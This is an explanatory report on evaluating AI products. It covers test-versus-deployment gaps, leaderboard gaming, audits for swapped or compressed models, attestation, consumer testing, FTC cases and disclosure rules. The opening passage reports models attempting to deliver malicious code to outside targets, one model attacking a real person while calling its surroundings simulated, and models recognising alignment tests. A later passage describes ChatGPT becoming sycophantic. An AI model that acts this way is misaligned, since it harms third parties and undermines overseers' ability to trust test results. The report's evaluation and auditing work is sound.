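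The gap between what a system says it would do and what it does matters for much less risky products too. The provider of the invented assistant might ask it whether it would recommend a painkiller without first checking for kidney disease. An answer of "no" would be weak evidence, because the assistant may still skip the check in a long conversation with an impatient customer.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 also never tried, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have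 gone further in an easier scenario.

The later Anthropic models also recognized that the scenarios were a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Their better results could come from better training or from recognizing the test more often, and more runs of the same scenarios would not settle which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. Anthropic had earlier found that biased reasoning was decreasing across its models, and it suspects that changes in training are the reason. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit training.

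GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking a real person.

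More realistic tests should help. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the earlier model remain even when the new model rewrites several messages. The provider of the invented assistant could also compare its answers in tests with its answers in the app. If the assistant refers 30 percent of kidney questions to a pharmacist in tests but only 10 percent of similar questions in the app, the test result is a poor guide to how it behaves there.

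### Special versions for the test

Sellers of other products have deliberately exploited the gap between tests and use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment as the cars drove on ordinary roads.

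An AI company can enter a different model in a test from the one it releases, whereas Volkswagen had to make the same car behave in two ways. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The version that earned second place was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this in its announcement but did not release that version. When the leaderboard's organizers added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

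Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organizers of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had allowed a few companies to test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before the Llama 4 release. The organizers also did not guarantee that a model on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the company then releases the winning version. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance shifts each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level. If some versions are better than others, picking the winner makes sense, but part of its lead is still luck. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove this error.

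Companies can also fit a model to the leaderboard itself. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a related set of test questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They recommend that organizers publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained to the organizers about unequal treatment, but the case for publishing every score does not depend on who makes it.

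The pharmacy chain in the invented example could take the same approach as the West Virginia researchers. Its pharmacists could ask questions through ordinary customer accounts that the provider cannot identify, instead of testing a demonstration version the provider supplies. They would then be testing the version customers use, at least on that day.

### Changes after the test

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become too agreeable, praising bad ideas and encouraging people's anger or doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Anyone who had tested ChatGPT in March would have tested a noticeably different product.

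OpenAI had tested the update too. The company later said its standard tests looked good and a small group of users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for excessive agreement and released the update. It thought new training signals had contributed to the problem, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so a trial that measured approval was unlikely to reveal the fault.

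A product can also change even if its model stays the same. In September 2025 Anthropic described three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. One sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third interfered with the choice of the next token. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

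Faults like these are hard to find because they affect only some users. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests at random, a test of 100 questions has about a 45 percent chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of missing it. In practice, follow-up requests tended to go to the same type of server, which made the faults even harder to detect from a single account. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about.

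Model developers often let business customers choose a dated version of a model, so the provider of the invented assistant can keep an update like OpenAI's from reaching the assistant without warning. But a dated version would not have prevented Anthropic's faults, and it lasts only until the developer retires it. The provider can also change the assistant itself, for instance by editing its instructions or replacing a leaflet. The pharmacy chain could require notice of every such change and a repeat of the tests, in addition to any legal duties that an update creates. To catch unannounced changes, the chain needs a way to detect them from the assistant's answers alone.

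### Detecting a different model from its answers

Many companies rent out models they did not train. A hosting company can cut its costs by storing a model's parameters less precisely, a form of compression known as quantization, or by sending some requests to a smaller model. It may also set the model up incorrectly. Customers see only text, and a single answer rarely reveals these changes or errors.

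*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed how a customer with a trusted copy of a model can check whether a hosting company runs the same one. For example, the customer could send 25 prompts to both models, ten times each. The two sets of 250 answers will differ even if the models are identical, because models pick words partly at random. The customer therefore tests whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

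Gao and colleagues' preferred test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions and two answers from the hosting company also match at 12, but a reference answer and a company answer match at only 9. The distance between the two sources is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the sources were the same, all three averages would be similar and the distance would be close to zero.

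To estimate how often chance would produce a distance of 6 or more, the customer pools the answers to each prompt and randomly labels half of them "reference" and half "service". Because the labels are random, any distance between the two groups comes from chance. The customer records the distance and repeats the process until it has 999 distances. If 9 of them are 6 or more, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1 percent. The 1 added to each number counts the original labels. Two identical sources would produce a distance this large only about 1 percent of the time. This is below the usual threshold of 5 percent, so the customer concludes that the hosting company is serving something different.

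With ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed models and models with hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4 percent of simulated trials. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from the model Meta had released. If all 31 had been faithful, a 5 percent threshold would have produced only one or two false alarms on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

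A failed test does not show why the answers differ or whether they are worse. Some services' answers were further from the reference than those of an entirely different model would have been, which could reflect a setup error as easily as a deliberate substitution. A passed test covers only the prompts used, and Gao and colleagues used prompts that asked for short continuations of Wikipedia articles. The provider of the invented assistant would want to test with questions about medicines.

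Later tests are meant to catch hosting companies that substitute a model only some of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest company might recognize unusual audit questions and send them to the genuine model, so its test uses ordinary ones. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor collects one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a copy of the reference model. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the others by the reference model's own probabilities. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so clustered ranks indicate that the service is running something else. In *DiFR*'s own method, the service and the checker share the seed that determines the model's random choices.

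Compression is harder to detect than a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a small model that stored each parameter in 16 bits with a version that used only 4. On a prompt that allowed very varied answers, the test flagged 42 percent of the compressed model's answers. If a company used the compressed version for 10 percent of requests, correctly flagged answers would make up 4.2 percent of the total, and an auditor would need about 3/0.042, or roughly 72 requests, for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. On a prompt that allowed little variation, the test flagged only 6 percent of the compressed model's answers, about the false-alarm rate.

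Honest companies may also run the same model with different software or different settings for how randomly it chooses words, such as temperature, so a test that looks for any difference will flag them too. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When another model answered 10 percent of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The method is useful for regular checks, but a single result is too uncertain to support an accusation.

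All these methods need a trusted reference because they measure only whether two sources differ. If the service and the reference both run the same compressed model, the test shows no difference. An auditor can download a model whose parameters are public and run it as the reference, though the largest models require expensive computers. Only the developer has the parameters of a closed model, so outsiders have to accept the developer's service as the reference.

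Customers can still use a service's past answers to detect change. The provider of the invented assistant could save several hundred answers on the day pharmacists approve it, then repeat the prompts every week and use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the new answers with the saved ones. A small p-value would be a reason to have the pharmacists review the assistant again, but it would not show whether the assistant had become better or worse. Nor would a large p-value show that the model was the right one in the first place.

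### Proving which model ran

A customer could ask the hosting company to prove which model it is running, instead of inferring the model from its answers. In one form of proof, a secure processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and parameters it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature on this statement, called an attestation, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved model. If even one parameter has changed, the fingerprints will not match.

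Attestation need not slow a system much. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that it slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, and researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secret keys from some secure processors. The fingerprint also covers only what the processor measures. For the invented assistant, it would need to include the provider's instructions, leaflets and filter, since a change to any of these can alter the advice.

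A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics in place of trusted hardware. The hosting company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the company to one set of parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the answer came from running the model with those parameters on the customer's question. In *NanoZK* (2026), the program that checks the proof compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. The company produces a separate proof for each layer of the model, so many computers can share the work.

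These proofs are still very slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing proof system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, though checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. At that speed, producing one proof for each of the assistant's 200,000 weekly conversations would keep about 128 machines running around the clock. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times on an ordinary processor for GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. With only 16 tokens of text, a proof took 104 seconds for the small version and 526 seconds for the large one.

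*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster method. The company commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, and the customer checks a sample of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, but each proof was larger, about 3.4 megabytes. The method is faster because it gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes that different models produce distinguishable numbers along the sampled path, whereas zkLLM relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. A company could also save money by proving only a random sample of its answers, provided it could not predict which ones customers would challenge.

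Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that a model gives good advice, and a model that recommends dangerous doses would pass as easily as a safe one. They become useful when someone has tested a model with a known fingerprint, because customers can then confirm that their answers come from that model. This check would expose a special test version, an unannounced update or a cheaper substitute. It would not detect evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves differently in tests has the same parameters, and therefore the same fingerprint, when customers use it.

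## What consumers can find out about an AI product

Most customers judge an AI product as they judge other purchases, by its price, its advertising, other people's opinions and their own experience. They will never compare two sets of answers statistically or check a signed fingerprint. For many tasks, their own experience with the product is a poor guide to its quality.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

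Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a table, before they pay. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by trying it. They may not be able to judge a credence good even afterwards. Car repair is a typical example, because a driver who pays for a new part may never learn whether the old one was faulty. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973.

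One product can have qualities of all three kinds. Customers of the invented medication assistant can look up which languages it supports, and they soon notice whether it is fast and polite. It is harder for them to tell whether its advice is sound, even after they follow it. Suppose it wrongly approves a painkiller for people on blood thinners, and the combination causes serious bleeding in 1 of every 100 who take it. The other 99 will probably conclude that the advice was good.

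Some AI output, such as a program that either runs or crashes, is easier to judge. Organisations, like consumers, can struggle to judge what they have bought. Granite School District in Utah uses AI weapons scanners made by Evolv. According to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, the district considers them an effective deterrent and has seen fewer weapons on campus since installing them. However, the district may never learn about weapons the scanners miss, even though it can count those they find.

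Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* compares AI users to Americans who bought canned meat before the food laws of 1906. The cans looked the same whatever was in them, and buyers who fell ill could not trace the illness to a product. Forum AI tests AI models, so it has an interest in persuading people that they need outside assessment, but the comparison is fair for credence goods.

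### How good products can lose to bad ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. His example was the used-car market.

Suppose half of all medication assistants are good and half are bad. A good one is worth $10 to a buyer and costs $7 to make, while a bad one is worth $2 and costs $1. Buyers who cannot tell them apart expect an average value of 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $2 = $6, so they offer no more than $6. The makers of good assistants would lose at least $1 on every sale, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only bad assistants remain, they offer at most $2, even though many would have paid $8 for a good one.

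The outcome depends on the share of assistants that are good, q. The average value is 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q dollars, which reaches $7 when q is 62.5 percent. Above that share, good assistants can stay on the market. But at a price of $7, their makers only break even, while makers of bad assistants earn $6 a sale, so every maker has a reason to cut quality.

Repeat purchases can prevent sellers from passing off a bad AI assistant as a good one. At a price of $10, a seller who does this earns $9 per sale, while an honest seller of a good assistant earns $3. If customers discover the deception after one purchase and never return, the dishonest seller earns only $9 from each of them, while the honest seller earns $12 over four purchases. Reputation has the same effect when customers warn each other. Neither works if nobody can recognise the bad advice, because the dishonest seller then earns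 $9 on every sale.

A warranty can also help consumers tell the two kinds of seller apart. Suppose serious errors affect 5 percent of a good assistant's customers and 50 percent of a bad one's, and a seller promises $20 to any customer who can show that the assistant made such an error. If customers notice every error, the promise costs the good seller $1 per customer and the bad seller $10. At a price of $10, the good seller still earns $2 per customer and the bad one loses $1, so only the good seller can afford the warranty. If customers notice only one error in ten, the promise costs the bad seller only $1 per customer, so the bad seller can profitably offer the same warranty.

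Real markets are less bleak than this example. Large AI companies have brands to protect, and their models have improved quickly. Still, sellers have more reason to invest in speed and friendliness than in accuracy when buyers can see only the first two. An organisation that can judge accuracy and publish the results weakens that incentive.

### What organised tests have found

Consumer organisations can test advice because their experts know the right answer or can look it up. In September 2025 the British organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and travel. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 55 out of 100 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity. ChatGPT, the most widely used tool in an accompanying survey, came second from bottom with 64. One question asked how to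 invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The figure was a deliberate mistake, as the allowance is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected it.

Other organisations have caught AI assistants making errors about products the organisations had tested themselves. Gemini gave the Lexus GX's reliability scores from Consumer Reports as a perfect 100, but Consumer Reports had given the car 46. In Australia, CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* describes how Meta AI recommended a portable cot whose mattress CHOICE's laboratory had found too soft, a possible suffocation risk. Kmart, which sold the cot, disputed this finding and produced passing results from other laboratories. These examples do not show how often such errors occur.

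A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covered news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025 they put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included citing pages that did not support the answer. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent.

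So that 45 percent is not an error rate in the usual sense. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do, and they have a stake in how AI companies use their work. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of the next worst assistant, mainly because 72 percent had sourcing problems. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its earlier study to 37 percent.

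The results also varied by question. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. People who test an assistant on simple facts they already know may therefore trust it too much on harder questions.

Product rankings can change from one test to the next. In a later Which? test of 15 personal finance questions, Gemini came first of five tools with 68 percent. Perplexity, which had won the earlier test, tied with ChatGPT for last place with 60 percent. The questions and marking criteria had changed, so this does not show that Perplexity got worse. Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. That is a reasonable objection to the ranking, but a weaker answer to individual errors, such as ChatGPT inventing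 a savings product.

Most of these tests also asked each question only once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, but some relied on old information or applied one UK nation's rules to the whole country. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

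### Whether testers used the real product

Voting is a useful subject for these tests because election offices publish the rules, and a wrong answer can cost someone their vote. In June 2026 researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit, put 2,400 election prompts to six chatbots, in English and Spanish, covering ten US states. As de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni report in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 71 percent of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent left out something important, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark worst, at 61 percent. In Spanish the overall figure fell to 55 percent. The researchers chose states with changing rules or a history of disputes, so the chatbots might do better elsewhere.

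They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which let other companies' software send requests to a model and make it practical to send hundreds of prompts automatically. But a company's own app may add instructions, filters and election safeguards that the developer interface lacks, as de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge. A company whose model scores badly can therefore object that the public would have seen better answers in its app. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the Which? finance test, saying that ChatGPT gave different results with its search tool switched on.

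Such objections may be correct, but a company can support them by running the same questions through both versions and publishing the results. The public version can also perform poorly. Muse Spark had the lowest score, and it was the only model the researchers tested by hand in the public chatbot, so its score is not directly comparable with the others.

The provider of the invented assistant rents the model through the developer interface, so that interface is the relevant one. If the developer's own chatbot relies on extra safeguards for medical questions, the provider has to build its own safeguards. A pharmacy chain that tried the developer's chatbot and liked the answers would have tested a different product from the provider's assistant.

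Public apps are hard to test partly because they can change during a study. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search feature replaced its written summaries with lists of links while a study of its voting answers was under way. Answers may also depend on who is asking. De la Fuente and colleagues used no accounts with saved chats or personal details, though many real users have both. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, describes a project studying such differences, but its researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions.

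Two tests of the same subject can produce very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 percent of election answers contained at least one factual error, three times the share that de la Fuente and colleagues classed as outdated or wrong. The studies used different questions and chatbots, and Forum AI's figure included long answers with only one error. Buyers comparing such figures need to check what each study counted as an error.

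### When sellers must prove their claims

Laws that punish sellers for false claims can help customers who cannot judge an AI product themselves. In the United States, advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim about performance before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against a company that lacks this evidence without proving that the claim was false. It has applied this rule to several AI products.

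| Company and product | What it advertised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98 percent accuracy | 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market; training on millions of faces | Not among the 100 best algorithms in government tests; training on about 100,000 people's faces and altered copies of them |
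| Evolv, weapons scanner | Detection of all weapons; fewer false alarms and 70 percent lower labour costs than metal detectors | A missed seven-inch knife, later used in a stabbing; a 50 percent false alarm rate after the school made the scanner more sensitive |

Workado's detector was barely better than tossing a coin, which would classify 50 percent of texts correctly. The company had promoted it for ordinary writing, but the FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic text effectively. Evidence has to match the advertised use, and a medical exam score would not match the hypothetical assistant's.

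The figure for IntelliVision's ranking comes from an FTC commissioner's statement, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). A product outside the top 100 could still be accurate enough for a home security camera, but IntelliVision had claimed to be among the best. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias.

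Under their settlements, Workado and IntelliVision may make claims about how well these products work only if they have competent and reliable evidence. What counts as such evidence for AI is still unsettled. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that companies will need to provide information about both testing and training.

Restrictions on future advertising may not deter other sellers much. In the lemons example, a seller earns up to $9 by passing off a bad assistant as a good one, and at most $1 by selling it honestly. If regulators catch one such seller in 20, the penalty would have to exceed $160 per sale to remove the $8 advantage. Customers may also stay with a seller after regulators act. Evolv's settlement gave many schools the right to cancel their contracts, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. But NYU Tandon's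 *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes strong loyalty and high satisfaction among Evolv's customers. They may have good reasons to stay, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that the scanners work when they cannot see what the scanners miss.

The requirement for evidence has continued under a new US administration. The FTC announced the IntelliVision case in December 2024, under President Biden, and brought the Workado case in 2025, after Ferguson became chairman under President Trump. In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, partly because of the new administration's AI policy. That case concerned what users might do with the tool, which could produce fake customer reviews. Going into 2026, the FTC therefore seemed more willing to pursue false claims about AI than to restrict tools because people might misuse them.

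Even vigorous enforcement covers only the claims that sellers make, and those claims can be vague. An advertisement for "helpful answers, day or night", for example, contains little that a regulator could measure.

### What a careful buyer can do

Which? advises people to ask specific questions, check the sources behind an answer, compare several tools and consult a professional when a mistake could be costly. Specific questions seem to help, since chatbots in the finance test often gave American information unless the question mentioned the UK. Comparing tools is less useful when they share a model or a source. For example, ChatGPT and Copilot, which Microsoft built largely on OpenAI's models, both missed the mistake about the ISA allowance.

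A purchasing department can do more. The pharmacy chain could run a trial in which pharmacists answer customers as usual while the assistant drafts answers that customers don't see. The pharmacists then grade the drafts. This tests the assistant on real customer questions, including badly worded ones, without putting anyone at risk.

Suppose the chain tries two assistants, each on 400 different questions. One makes mistakes on 20 (5 percent) and the other on 32 (8 percent). The difference is 3 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the assistants may be equally good. The chain would need about 1,050 questions for each assistant to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. It could probably use fewer if it gave both assistants the same questions, so that neither got an easier set.

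Trials can miss some kinds of failure. New York's police tried Evolv's scanners in the subway in 2024, and StateScoop reported that the Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure" because of its many false alarms. Scanning ordinary passengers can reveal false alarms, but testers have to carry weapons through the scanners to find out how many go undetected. The pharmacy chain should likewise add questions about combinations that its pharmacists know to be dangerous, since few may come up during the trial.

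It should also measure how much staff time the product takes. Granite School District pays $280,000 to lease its scanners for four years, but the security staff who run them cost $250,000 a year, or $1 million over the lease. For a buyer like this, a false promise of lower labour costs could matter more than the price of the equipment.

The contract can then turn the trial result into a kind of warranty. The chain could require the provider to put its performance claims in writing, allow repeat tests and accept cancellation without a fee if the error rate rises above an agreed limit. In the lemons example, a warranty failed when customers could not recognise errors. This one has a better chance of working because pharmacists can recognise many of them.

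To enforce such a limit, the chain needs its own record of errors, because customers rarely know that an answer was wrong and so can't be relied on to complain. Pharmacists could review 200 randomly chosen conversations each week. If they found mistakes in four, the best estimate would be 2 percent, or 4,000 of the 200,000 weekly conversations. The true number could plausibly be from about 1,100 to 10,000, but combining several weeks of reviews would narrow the range. For each mistake, the chain should record the question, the answer, the date and, where possible, the version of the assistant.

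A small independent pharmacy may not have the staff to run trials of an AI assistant, and an individual customer certainly does not. Buyers rarely publish their trials, so the next buyer has to start again. Even a large pharmacy chain will probably miss failures that occur once in 20,000 questions, and it can judge the assistant only by its answers. It cannot find out what data the developer trained the model on, or which tests the model failed before release, unless the companies tell it.

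## What disclosure tells buyers and regulators

Each company in an AI product's supply chain knows things that the next one cannot see. Companies pass on some of this information in documents, either by choice or because a law requires it. In the invented example, the model developer describes its model to the provider, the provider describes the assistant to the pharmacy chain, and the pharmacy chain tells customers what they are using. Along the way, a document of more than 200 pages can be reduced to one line on a phone screen.

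### From the model developer to the end user

| Who informs whom | Usual document | Example of a legal duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer to provider | Model card, technical documentation | EU AI Act, Article 53: enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations | August 2025 |
| Model developer to the public | System card, safety framework | California's SB 53: a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model | January 2026 |
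| Provider to deployer | Instructions for use | EU AI Act, Article 13: intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, for high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| Provider or deployer to end user | On-screen notice | EU AI Act, Article 50: a notice that one is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | August 2026 |

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses, training data and test results, with separate results for different groups of people. Large developers now publish system cards too, which cover a model together with its safeguards and describe the tests the developer ran before release. Much of a leading model's system card is about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. From that card, the provider of the invented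 assistant probably would not learn how often the model recommends a painkiller without asking about kidney disease.

The law does not fill this gap. Under Article 53, the documentation for firms that build on a model must cover at least its permitted uses, size, input formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results. SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarise their risk assessments, but only for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The summaries do not have to cover the risk that an assistant harms individual customers in separate incidents.

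Article 13 would help the pharmacy chain more, because it covers the finished product. The provider would have to state how accurate the assistant is, when it could be dangerous and how people should supervise it. This duty applies only to systems the law classes as high-risk, which could include the assistant if it counts as a medical device. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duty to the dates in the table, so for now the chain may have to ask for much of this information in its contract.

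Customers learn the least from disclosure. They know to be careful when they read that an assistant is an AI, but they don't learn which risks to watch for. Since January 2025, California law has required more of hospitals and clinics. If generative AI writes a message about a patient's health and no clinician reviews it, the message must disclose that AI wrote it and explain how to reach a human.

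### What model developers disclose

A foundation model is a general model, such as a large language model, that other companies can build products on. Since 2023 a group of university researchers has scored developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They award points for up to 100 items of information that a company discloses, such as its main sources of training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

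Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information for six of the 13 companies themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

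Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Buyers therefore cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized questions, which was the problem with the GSM8K mathematics benchmark.

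According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. This may be because a business customer can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, which a consumer usually can't do, but four companies are too few to establish a cause. A high score doesn't mean a model is good, because the index rewards companies for publishing information regardless of what it shows.

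### Public records of AI medical devices

US companies usually have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a medical device, and the FDA publishes summaries of its reviews. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford examined the summaries for 130 AI devices. The summaries for 126 devices described only tests on past data, and those for 93 gave no evidence of testing at more than one site.

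The record has since grown much longer but not much more informative. A 2025 analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* scored the summaries for 1,012 AI devices on 17 points, such as whether they described the training data. The average score was 3.3, and it rose by less than one point after the FDA issued guidance in 2021. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure.

These summaries leave out much of what the regulator knows, because companies submit it in confidence. A hospital that reads one can learn that the FDA was satisfied, but often not why.

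### A label for hospital software

One of the most detailed mandatory labels for AI covered prediction tools, such as sepsis alerts, in American hospitals' record software. The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96 percent had it in 2021. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. The rule drew on a label that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation first created for its own sepsis model, according to the institute's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

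The label named the tool's developer and funder and described its output and its intended and unsuitable uses, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says it also covered the training data, known risks, validation, performance and monitoring plans. Users had to be able to open a plain-language version from within the software.

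ONC expected the labels to help hospitals choose more accurate tools, and estimated that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. If a label on Epic's first sepsis model had disclosed that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, a hospital could have asked how the model performed under a clinical definition. But a label that gave only Epic's own accuracy figure would have misled the hospital.

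In December 2025 the agency, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop the labels. President Trump had ordered agencies to review rules that might hold back AI. ASTP/ONC (2025) also argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the labels, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It had found no evidence that the labels had led hospitals to remove poor tools or test tools on their own patients. Developers complained that companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without a label, and the agency conceded that it lacked authority to treat all developers alike.

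The complaint about uneven treatment is fair, but the argument about use is weak. The labels had existed for less than a year, and a hospital committee that reads one before buying a tool would not normally say so publicly. For its claim about clinicians, the agency cited a letter from an association of software developers, which had a stake in the outcome and wrote less than four months after the labels became compulsory.

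There is also little evidence that hospitals used the labels. In a letter opposing the proposal, the California Department of Justice (2026) described an inquiry it began in 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on sellers' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how the tools worked. These responses show that hospitals needed information, but not that the labels supplied it.

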